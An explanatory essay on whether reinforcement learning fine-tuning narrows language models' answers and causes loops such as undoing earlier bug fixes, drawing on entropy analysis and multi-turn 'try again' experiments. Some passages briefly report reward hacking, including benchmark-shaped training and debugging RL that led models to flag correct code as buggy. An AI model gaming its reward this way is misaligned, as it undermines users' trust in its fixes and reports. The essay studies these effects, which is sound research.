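# Whether reinforcement learning fine-tuning makes language models brittle and self-contradictory

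## The two-bug loop and the explanations offered for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. In reinforcement learning (RL), one of the later stages of building a model, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of these models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from this stage. Some researchers suspect that RL on narrow, automatically graded tasks may also make a model brittle outside those tasks, and lead it to repeat answers that have already failed and contradict what it wrote a few messages earlier.

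Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a concrete example of the suspected problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, released on 25 November 2025. Someone is "vibe coding", or getting a model to write a program by asking for it in plain language. The user finds a bug and asks for a fix. The model agrees effusively, but its new code contains a second bug. When the user points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first bug. The two bugs can alternate like this indefinitely. Sutskever said he was not sure how this was possible. He named no model and described no particular session, so the story illustrates something he expected listeners to recognise and does not document an observed failure.

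It bothered him that the same models do very well on hard benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He offered two possible explanations. The one he called more "whimsical" was that RL may make models "too single-minded and narrowly focused" and somewhat unaware of what is going on, though he granted that it makes them more aware in other ways.

His other explanation concerns the people who choose the training tasks. The first stage of training uses all the text available, but RL needs tasks that somebody designs, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new ones. Those teams want the model to look good on release day, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks, probably without intending to. If models also generalise poorly, meaning that skill on the training tasks does not carry over to different ones, they would get excellent test scores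 and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary use. Patel replied that human researchers do the real "reward hacking" (earning a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure). A week later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build RL tasks, for example to teach a model to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

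Sutskever added an analogy about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorises every proof technique. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations. When Patel asked what the second student had done before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that some people simply have "it", and he did not think pre-training was a match for that.

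Neither explanation came with data. Benchmark-shaped training would account for the gap between test scores and everyday use, but by itself it doesn't explain why the first bug comes back rather than a third one appearing. Single-mindedness explains the loop more directly, though it leaves vague what exactly the model is unaware of. Testing either idea requires some knowledge of how the training works.

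### How developers train a language model

Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives and has no particular habit of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers then train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts.

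In RL fine-tuning, the model samples its own answers and is trained on their scores instead of imitating supplied answers. With preference rewards, the score is a prediction of which answer people would like better, usually made by a separate model trained on human judgements. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by testing whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing verifiable rewards because every prompt in the training data allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise could drown out the training signal.

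A made-up example shows what an update does. The task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests use an odd-length list, an even-length list and an empty list. The model samples eight programs. Three pass every test and score 1. Five fail and score 0, mostly because they don't account for the two middle elements of an even-length list. Each program's weight in the update is its score minus the average score of 0.375, so a passing program gets +0.625 and a failing one gets −0.375. The training step then shifts the parameters to make each token of the passing programs slightly more probable at its position and each token of the failing programs slightly less probable. Widely used algorithms add scaling and limits on step size to this basic procedure, which developers repeat over a great many tasks.

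The score in this example records only whether a program passed. If two of the three good programs sort the list with a library function and the third does the same job by hand, training reinforces the library approach twice and the hand-written one once. The example also gives no reward for responding well to a failed test, because the attempt ends when the tests run.

Grading is even coarser on long tasks. As Sutskever described current practice to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, a grader scores that solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. A model that breaks something at step 40 and repairs it at step 900 therefore gets the same credit for both steps.

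The median exercise is single-turn RL, in which the model gets one prompt, gives one answer and receives one score. In multi-turn RL, the reward depends on a whole exchange, in which the model makes several attempts and gets some feedback between them. The difference can be small in practice. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned ordinary mathematics problems into multi-turn training by adding the words "try again" after each wrong answer and letting the model continue while it could still see its earlier attempts.

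A model's context is everything it has as input at a given moment, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies, any files it has opened and the output of any commands. A model ordinarily has no other memory of a conversation. The harness, the software that runs the model's actions and assembles its input, controls what goes into the context. Anthropic's *best practices* guide for its coding tool Claude Code warns that the context fills up fast and that performance degrades as it does. The guide also says that the tool automatically summarises older history when space runs short. Afterwards, the exact text of an earlier fix may be gone.

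The last term is entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over its possible answers. It equals −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y. A model that splits its probability evenly over four answers has an entropy of 2 bits. If it instead gives one answer 97% and the other three 1% each, its entropy is about 0.24 bits, and it will nearly always produce the same answer. Entropy often falls during RL, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, which covers this stage of training, still counts "entropy collapse" as a first-class research problem.

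### What Sutskever's remarks would predict

His remarks run together several claims that could be true or false independently.

One is narrowing, a fall in the variety of a model's answers during RL. Asked again after a failure, a narrowed model should give the same wrong answer again. Liu and colleagues made this countable with the notion of an effective answer, one that the model has not already given in an earlier turn of the same exchange. Narrowing predicts fewer effective answers after RL than before, on the same problems. It does not straightforwardly predict the two-bug loop, in which the answer changes every time. To get an alternation out of narrowing, something has to differ from one turn to the next, and in Sutskever's story something does: the user complains about a different bug. A model with one strongly preferred response to each complaint would flip between them. That is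 possible, but it is a more particular claim than "RL reduces variety". (Narrowing is also separate from the likeness *between* different companies' models, which Sutskever blamed on pre-training. He thought RL was where they start to differ.)

Another claim is that the model loses awareness of the earlier turns, meaning that they are in the context but have too little effect on what it writes next. An experimenter can check this by deleting or altering those turns. If the model's third answer stays the same, the history had no effect on it. However, a model can recall the history correctly and still fail to act on it. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to keep track of formatting rules that a user adds, changes and withdraws during a conversation. On conversations like those in training, the model wrote out the correct list of current and withdrawn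 rules on 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules at more than twice the rate of the model they had started from. All the training they had added up to that point was supervised, so a model can start reverting to things the user has told it to drop without any added RL.

The claim that skill does not transfer predicts large gains on problems that resemble the training tasks and small gains, or losses, on others, which may well include debugging with an impatient user. Specialists still disagree about how serious this is. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described models becoming extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or a training task and never getting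 past that. He thought this unlikely, since he already sees skills learned through RL generalise in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel "dumb" after a month or so. Both are impressions from people close to the work, and either poor transfer or rising expectations could produce the cycle Schulman describes.

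### Explanations that need no reinforcement learning

Language models strongly tend to repeat text already in their context, and this alone might produce a loop. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that recording a failed action in the context together with its error message made the model more likely to write the same action again. Most of the effect came from the mere presence of the text. If copying is to blame, repetition should rise when the failed code stays in the context word for word and fall when a description replaces it, and the pattern should already appear before RL. Copying could also explain the two-bug loop. By the third message the context holds one program with the first bug and one with the second, so a model told to fix the second bug could copy the program that contains the first.

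Missing history would cause the loop in the opposite way. Suppose the model receives only the current version of the code and a request to fix it. Each version then depends only on the one before, so Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ), where f is the model's rule for turning one version into the next. If f turns program P into Q and Q into P, the sequence alternates between them forever, and nothing in the input ever shows that P has been tried. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, ran loops of this kind and found cycles, some of them alternating between a correct program and an incorrect one. Missing history would therefore explain the alternation in Sutskever's example, but his example is a short chat, where the earlier messages would normally still be in the context. The explanation fits better with long sessions after the harness has summarised the early part, or with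 a setup that hands each fix to a fresh copy of the model.

Keeping the full text of every failed attempt in the context should make the loop worse if the cause is copying and better if it is missing history, so an experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. The advice in Anthropic's guide fits the copying explanation. It recommends that after two failed corrections the user clear the context, because it has filled up with failed approaches, and start again with a better prompt that includes what they have learned. Including those lessons matters because in Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed attempt and simply retrying led to more repetition than any other arrangement, since it restored the input that had produced the failure.

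Another possible explanation is that the bug is hard. Two requirements may conflict in the code, so that any simple change that satisfies one breaks the other. Programmers call this a regression, and people often cause them too. If difficulty is the cause, failures should cluster on harder problems, and wrong answers should vary more than they repeat. RL on bug-fixing should also help, because it makes the model better at the job. One case in *BuggyMLE* (2026) follows that pattern. On a machine-learning project with ten planted bugs, a 9-billion-parameter model kept rewriting the main script, never touched the library files where the bugs were, and fixed none of them. After RL on such tasks, the same model fixed seven in a single turn and all ten within 20 turns. One example proves little about the average, but someone who saw only the first run could easily have taken it for single-mindedness,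 even though the model had not yet had the bug-fixing RL.

### Why the comparison has to be one model before and after

People mostly see the two-bug loop in finished products, which have been through every stage of training and run inside a harness. They can't tell from the loop alone which of these caused it. Comparing products from two companies doesn't help, because their pre-training text, fine-tuning examples and software all differ. Comparing one model saved just before the RL stage and again just after it, on the same problems and with the same context and sampling settings, would settle the question.

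It is important to compare the finished model with the version just before RL, because earlier training stages also change a model's behavior. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning alone left the Arabic-language model of that name prone to loops of repeated text, which a later stage corrected. In one line of models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning had already cut the variety of answers to grade-school mathematics problems to 36% of the base model's. An experimenter who compared the base model with the finished one would attribute that loss to RL. A few developers publish the intermediate versions. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses four versions of the open model OLMo 2: the base model, the supervised version, a version trained on preference data, and the final one trained with verifiable rewards. Only a comparison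 of the last two isolates the effect of RL with verifiable rewards.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after multi-turn RL. They put both versions in identical situations partway through a task, drew 16 next actions from each, and scored the actions. The RL version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a simple grid game, so it was no better step for step. When the researchers inserted a wrong action immediately before the choice, the RL version did better in 67.3% of cases in the coding task and 65.7% in the game. When both versions continued from the same inserted errors, the RL version solved the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the version before multi-turn RL.

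This is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL as such makes models bad at dealing with their own mistakes. It doesn't settle whether single-turn RL does, because Zhu and colleagues rewarded whole exchanges, which encourages models to recover from errors. A test of Sutskever's suspicion therefore has to specify the kind of RL.

Even comparing the same model before and after RL can mislead if the experimenter counts repeats only among failures. The version after RL usually solves more problems, so the ones it still fails are a harder set, and a higher rate of repetition there might reflect the problems more than the training. Gumaan faced the same difficulty when comparing models of different sizes, and avoided it by giving every model an identical set of prepared mistakes instead of collecting each model's own. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of RL from the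 effect of extra practice on narrow tasks. That requires a third copy of the model, trained on the same tasks by imitation.

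## Why rewarding correct answers could make a model repeat itself

Narrowing is easiest to see in a toy model. Suppose the model can give only a few answers to a problem and has a separate adjustable number, called a logit and written z(a), for each answer a. The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities: π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all answers b. Raising one answer's logit makes that answer more likely and the others less likely. A real language model instead writes its answer token by token and uses the same parameters for every problem.

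### What one update does

Each answer a gets a score r(a), which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let P be the probability that the model answers correctly, which is also its average score. RL adjusts the logits so as to increase P. Raising z(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up these effects over the correct answers gives

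∂P/∂z(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − P).

One update changes an answer's logit by the learning rate, times the answer's current probability, times its score minus the average score. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove this rule for the basic policy-gradient algorithm in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. The current probability is a factor because the model learns only from answers it samples, and it samples more probable answers more often.

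Suppose the model gives correct solution A with probability 0.3, a different correct solution B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6, so P is 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, the logits of A and B rise by 0.18 and 0.06, and the logit of the wrong answer falls by 0.24. The new probabilities are about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both correct solutions are now more likely, but A has gone from 3 times as likely as B to 3.4 times as likely, and the next update starts from that wider gap.

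Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is expected to grow in proportion to the difference between those probabilities, so the more likely answer pulls further ahead. Eventually the model stops producing the rarer answer. If the rarer answer's probability falls to 0.01 and the model samples eight answers per problem, that answer appears in fewer than 8% of groups and earns no credit in the rest. Two correct answers that start out equally likely also diverge, because chance gives one of them more samples in some early batch and training then amplifies the difference.

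The reward doesn't require a model to repeat itself, since a model that splits its answers evenly between A and B gets the same reward as one that always gives A. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many probability distributions achieve the maximum reward, and that a small penalty for moving away from the starting model can determine which one is best. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches one that gives only the starting model's correct answers, in their original proportions, so in the example A would remain three times as likely as B. Lochab and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both left this penalty out, so their results apply to a common way of running RL, but not to every way.

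d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested the feedback loop by breaking it. While training small models, they stored one example of each distinct correct solution a model had found, and kept training on the stored examples equally often even if the model had stopped producing them. Averaged over five kinds of task, two correct answers to the same problem differed 37.6% of the time with this replay and 0.4% of the time without it. The models also found a correct answer within eight attempts 74.8% of the time, against 44.4%. Ordinary training for half as long again closed neither gap. Some of the benefit comes simply from remembering a success, since storing only one solution per problem gave 58% of the gain in variety, but the result is hard to explain if sampling has nothing to do with narrowing.

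### Entropy during real training runs

Cui and colleagues ran RL on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics and programming problems. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy rose so regularly as entropy fell that the researchers fitted a formula to the relationship, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. By this formula, accuracy can't rise above b − a, the value it reaches when entropy is zero.

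They also derived that entropy should fall when the answers the model already favours score above average. A rare answer that scores well pushes entropy up. In their runs, the favoured answers kept scoring better, especially on easy problems, and entropy kept falling.

Cui and colleagues average entropy over tokens, so it measures how unsure the model is about each next fragment of text, not how varied its finished answers are. Lochab and colleagues note that a model can stay uncertain from token to token while settling on a few solutions. Cui and colleagues also say that other researchers saw different patterns when using different models or data that the model did not generate itself.

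Entropy also depends on details of the training algorithm, such as clipping, which limits how much each training step can change the probability of an output. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even when rewards are random and the model has nothing to learn from them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports a case where Cui and colleagues' formula implied constant entropy but the measured entropy changed with the clipping. Developers can also deliberately slow the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary by Cui and colleagues for users of the training library verl, penalising large changes to the tokens that drive the fall kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. A 32-billion-parameter model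 trained this way averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8% after ordinary training, so at least in that case the model could improve without becoming so narrow.

### From low entropy to repeated answers

To connect narrowing with repetition, Liu and colleagues use the collision probability, the chance that two answers sampled independently from the same model are identical. For each answer, the chance of drawing it twice is its probability squared, so

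Coll = Σ π(a)².

Low entropy forces this number up. Coll is the average of π(a) over the answers the model gives, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The average of log π(a) is minus the entropy, so Coll ≥ exp(−H), with entropy measured in natural logarithms. (With entropy in bits, the bound is 2 to the power −H.)

Take a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that training changes these to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03.

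| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Lower bound on the collision probability | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Collision probability | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Chance that five samples all match | 3.4% | 59% |
| Average number of different answers in five samples | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The last row is the number of effective answers five turns would produce if each were an independent draw. It shows how a moderate-looking change in probabilities can turn a model that usually varies its answers into one that mostly repeats them. Liu and colleagues measured fewer effective answers after single-turn RL.

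But at the second turn, the model sees its first answer and the user's reply, so its next answer is not an independent draw from the same probabilities. A model that gives some answer 90% of the time when first asked might never repeat it after hearing that it is wrong. It might also repeat it more than 90% of the time if it tends to copy what is already in the context, as Gumaan found small models do with failed actions. Liu and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities stay fixed whatever the user says. They justify this by correctly noting that single-turn RL doesn't guarantee the ability to handle several turns, but a model trained this way could still have that ability.

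### What a model gains by using its failures

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing answers. A parallel policy draws every attempt from the same probabilities, given only the question. A sequential policy can also use the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Because a sequential policy can ignore this history, every parallel policy is also a sequential one, so the best sequential policy must succeed within k attempts at least as often as the best parallel policy.

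Suppose the correct answer in the narrowed example is the one with probability 0.03. Three independent attempts will include it only 8.7% of the time, down from 48.8% when its probability was 0.2. But a model that never repeats a rejected answer will always find it by the third attempt, however unlikely it was on the first attempt, because there are only three answers to try.

The inequality compares the best possible policies of each kind, but training may not produce either. A model trained with single-turn RL also doesn't become a parallel policy, since it still has the whole conversation in its context. In Liu and colleagues' more detailed version of the argument, the chance of success rises from one turn to the next because the model rules out answers that have failed. If a model copied its failed answers instead, that chance would fall, and the model could do worse over several turns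 than if it had forgotten each attempt. Single-turn RL never rewards a model for using its failures, but the model may have learned to do so earlier, from pre-training or supervised examples, and the inequality doesn't predict whether that skill survives.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Narrowing would do less damage if updates stopped once the model could solve a problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most updates in ordinary RL come after that point. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called Pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is first-try accuracy. Developers often sample eight answers per problem during training. If one is correct, the estimate of p is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row would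 be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. One lucky success could overstate p, but even a p of 0.05 gives a Pass@256 of 99.9998%. Further updates on that problem can raise Pass@1 but can't noticeably raise Pass@256, and they still concentrate the model's probability on the answers it already favours.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems. The share of training weight on problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks outside the training data, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt (Pass@1) barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

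They then varied which problems the model could learn from. Updating only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems it solved more often tended to lower Pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model failed 256 times, though a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. So a falling Pass@256 doesn't mean that RL taught the model nothing new. The evidence comes from one training set and models of one size, with a single training run per method.

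The toy model cannot produce this decline, because the expected update on a problem always raises P for that problem, and Pass@k rises with P. Replacing a correct solution B with A does not lower the success rate on a problem where A works. For Pass@256 to fall on benchmarks outside the training set, updates on some problems must have reduced the chance of success on others.

### How wrong answers could come to repeat

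This kind of spillover matters even more for Sutskever's example, which is about failure, because the derivation so far explains only why a model would repeat correct answers.

If the model never solves a problem in training, all eight of its answers score 0. None beats the average, so there is no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL fine-tuning, calls this "advantage collapse" and notes that it also happens when all eight answers are correct. The model learns only from problems where some of its answers are right and others are wrong. Such problems can be scarce. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' runs without replay, only 16% of updates on average involved a mix of right and wrong answers, and only 2% did for Python tasks.

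On problems with mixed results, the update discourages repeated mistakes. Suppose a correct answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The update lowers the logit of the common mistake by 0.20 and that of the rare one by 0.04, so the ratio of their probabilities shrinks from 5 to about 4.3. The model makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes are slightly more varied. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly finds in experiments that correct samples sharpen existing patterns of reasoning and incorrect ones promote exploration.

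Some training recipes also penalise wrong answers on problems the model never solves. Chen and colleagues score each wrong answer as −1 instead of only comparing it with the rest of its group, so if all eight answers are wrong, the update still pushes the model away from all eight. This is how updates on unsolved problems alone could improve their model.

If RL makes a model repeat wrong answers, the effect has to come mainly from training on other problems, through shared parameters. Suppose a single parameter scales all the logits on every problem. Training on solvable problems would increase it, because the favoured answers there are usually right. On an unsolved problem where three wrong answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doubling the logits changes these to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.50, although the model has learned nothing from those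 answers.

There is some evidence for this kind of spillover. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell during RL even on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts from inside it. Models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models the coupling between problems mathematically and finds that removing a direction of change shared by all the problems prevents collapse entirely, while adding it back causes collapse. That paper studies RL without answer keys, where the model rewards itself and can reinforce a wrong majority answer. Verifiable rewards put different pressure on wrong answers, so the result is better evidence for the general mechanism than for the size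 of the effect. The paper also finds a second kind of coupling that protects against collapse, so sharing parameters doesn't always make things worse.

### Why low entropy doesn't produce the two-bug loop

Suppose a model answers each complaint by sampling independently from two programs, one with the first bug (probability q) and one with the second (probability 1 − q). The chance that five answers strictly alternate is q²(1 − q)², which is 6.25% when the programs are equally likely and 0.81% when one has probability 0.9. Under this assumption, lower entropy makes the loop less likely.

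The loop becomes likely in the case already mentioned, where the model strongly prefers one response to each complaint. If the model responds to a complaint about either bug by returning the program with the other bug 90% of the time, it will switch four times in a row 66% of the time, compared with 6% if it were equally likely to return either program. Low entropy would keep such a loop going, but it wouldn't explain why a complaint about one bug leads back to the other.

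A badly chosen reward might make a model contradict itself, even if its answers stay as varied as before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which RL for debugging, with unit tests as the only reward, taught models to see bugs in correct code. A model with that habit could undo a good fix when asked to look again.

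## Experiments that ask a model to try again

According to the entropy argument, single-turn RL should leave a model with fewer different answers to give when it fails, assuming the user's replies change nothing. Researchers can test that assumption by giving a model a problem with a checkable answer and replying "try again" after each wrong attempt for a few turns. Several groups have done this since 2024, usually while looking for a training method that makes models better at using such replies.

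### Effective answers before and after RL

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test, counting the effective (distinct) answers a model gives over several turns. A model that answers 12, 12, 15, 12, 15 has given two effective answers in five turns, a share of 40%. Five identical answers score 20%, and five different ones score 100%. The two-bug loop would also score 40% over five turns because it alternates between two programs. The loop therefore counts as repetition, but a model that gives one wrong answer four times and then switches would get the same score.

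They compared publicly released models from before and after single-turn RL. The models' developers had used four different algorithms, which differ in the details of the update described earlier.

| Model size (parameters) | RL algorithm | Effective answers before RL | Effective answers after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
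| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The share of effective answers fell after RL in every pair. The table isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the pairs also differ in model size, starting model and training data. It does show that small models repeat themselves a lot even without RL. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had a smaller share of effective answers before RL than the 32-billion-parameter model had after it.

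Most of the "before" models are base models, which keeps supervised fine-tuning out of the comparison. But some of the variety in a base model's answers may come from following the exchange poorly. If so, RL that taught it to answer coherently would lower the share without making the model worse at reconsidering. The 15.4% figure is also a little puzzling, because effective answers divided by five turns would give at least 20%. It must come from longer exchanges or from turns in which the model gave no countable answer.

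Liu and colleagues also trained a model themselves, the 3-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, using single-turn RL on mathematics problems. In about 70% of the cases where it got a problem wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time. They measured this after training, so it doesn't show how much of the repetition RL caused. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes two exchanges in which the same chat model repeats itself without the extra training. In one, the problem asks for an odd number t below 23 such that t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The model tried 17, which is correct, but rejected it after an arithmetic mistake. It then settled on 19 and repeated that answer, with the same faulty calculation, until its turns ran out.

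Liu and colleagues publish examples that include one problem both before and after training. The problem assigns numbers to the letters of the alphabet in a repeating pattern with one unknown value, X, and the correct answer is 1. Before RL, the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. After single-turn RL, it answered 2 five times, and from the second turn on its reasoning was the same word for word.

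This clearly shows narrowing, but it also exposes a problem with the grading. The model's fourth answer before RL was correct but scored 0, presumably because the model wrote "X = 1" where the checking program expected a bare number. After an automatic reply marked this answer wrong, the model switched to one that was actually wrong. After RL, the model wrote bare numbers, so some of its improvement on these tests may come from how it formats its answers.

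### Rewarding later attempts

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the same problems and the same algorithm but training on "try again" exchanges of up to five attempts, which end at the first correct answer. Later successes earn less, so training still favors answering correctly the first time. In one published example, a correct third attempt earned 0.25 instead of 1. They also subtract a repetition penalty of a constant times (1 − E/T), where E is the number of effective answers and T is the number of turns. The penalty is 0.8 of the constant for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

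They compared the resulting model, making up to five attempts with feedback, against a single-turn RL model making five independent attempts. This tested the theory's contrast between sequential and parallel policies on real models. The model trained on several attempts succeeded up to 14% more often with similar compute. Training with up to ten attempts gave no significant further gain. Replacing the feedback message with a blank in both training and testing lowered peak performance by more than 8%, but the message's exact wording made little difference.

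The share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90% during this training. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the reward directly penalised repetition, so the model was trained on the behaviour that the share measures. The share may also rise with accuracy alone. A problem solved on the first attempt has one effective answer in one turn, or 100%. If the average includes solved problems, solving more of them on the first attempt raises it.

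Mu and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty separately, using a related training method of their own. On problems it never solved, their model gave an average of 2.04 different answers over five turns with the penalty and 1.76 without it. The model solved 31.9% of the problems it had missed on the first attempt, compared with 30.9% without the penalty, so most of the benefit came from practising with feedback. Even with the penalty, the model usually gave only about two different answers to a problem it never solved, which is useful context for the figure of over 90%.

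### The tests on which single-turn RL lowered scores

Single-turn RL usually raised these models' success rates, even when they had several attempts. Liu and colleagues report success within five turns for five chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions, before and after single-turn RL on mathematics. The RL version scored higher in 37 of the 45 comparisons, lower in 7 and the same in one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 52.3% to 79.7% on problems like those in training and from 68.0% to 93.0% on grade-school mathematics. It could repeat its failed answers more often and still solve more problems, because fewer of its first answers were wrong.

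All seven losses came on multiple-choice tests of general or scientific knowledge. The same 3-billion-parameter model fell from 75.2% to 66.8% on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.5% to 50.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repetition hurts scores most on these tests, because with four options, a model that never repeated a rejected one would be certain to succeed by the fourth turn. A model that ignored the replies and guessed at random on every turn would succeed within five turns 76% of the time (1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76). A score of 50.8% is well below that, so the model must often have repeated an option after being told it was wrong.

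Lost knowledge or chance could also explain part of the drop. Most of the starting models' scores are multiples of 1/128 to within rounding, which suggests that many of the tests used samples of 128 questions. At that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a few of the seven losses are small enough to be chance. But four exceed 8 points, and all seven are on multiple-choice tests, which would be odd if they were due to chance.

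Training on several attempts beat single-turn RL in 39 of the 45 comparisons and did worse in two. The gain was largest where repetition had hurt accuracy most, and the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored below its starting point on GPQA, at 56.9%. The results also depended on the training data. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, training on several attempts did worse than single-turn RL on three of the nine tests, including grade-school mathematics.

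The gains on multiple-choice tests do not show that the model reasons better about its mistakes. Mu and colleagues print an exchange about a GPQA chemistry question in which a model trained by the method of Liu and colleagues answered B, A, B, D and finally C, which was correct. It repeated the same reasoning each time and changed only the ending. The exchange contains four effective answers and counts as a success, but a user who wanted to understand the chemistry would have learned nothing from it. The measure itself also needs careful interpretation, because more distinct answers can mean better revision or just more guessing, and a model that gives fewer may have ruled out the implausible ones.

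### Separating RL from single-turn practice

Mu and colleagues trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter chat model on the same mathematics problems in several ways. One copy was trained by imitation, which provides a control that a before-and-after comparison lacks. They gave each copy up to five attempts per question, with the reply "Incorrect. Please think again." between attempts. The table shows average success rates on three mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests.

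| Training | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 34.8% | 57.9% |
| Single-turn imitation of answers | 43.9% | 59.5% |
| Single-turn RL | 44.6% | 57.9% |
| Imitation after up to five attempts | 46.7% | 63.2% |
| RL over up to five attempts | 48.5% | 71.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.5% | 71.5% |

Single-turn RL and single-turn imitation gave almost the same results. Both raised the mathematics score, mainly because the model got more problems right on the first attempt, and neither did much for the multiple-choice scores. After single-turn RL, the model could barely correct itself on later turns. Because imitation gave such similar results, much of this weakness probably comes from practising only first answers, whatever the training method. The two methods differed more on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where single-turn RL raised the multiple-choice average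 from 63.8% to 65.7% and imitation lowered it slightly.

Once training included several attempts, RL beat plain imitation by 8.6 points on the multiple-choice tests. DRIFT gets about the same benefit without running new exchanges throughout training. It collects 16 exchanges per problem from the starting model, then trains the model to imitate the last answer in each, with far more weight on exchanges that earned a high reward. A success on the third attempt gets about five times as much weight if the two earlier wrong answers were different than if they were the same. The benefit therefore appears to come from training on exchanges that contain failures and scoring some ways of recovering higher than others.

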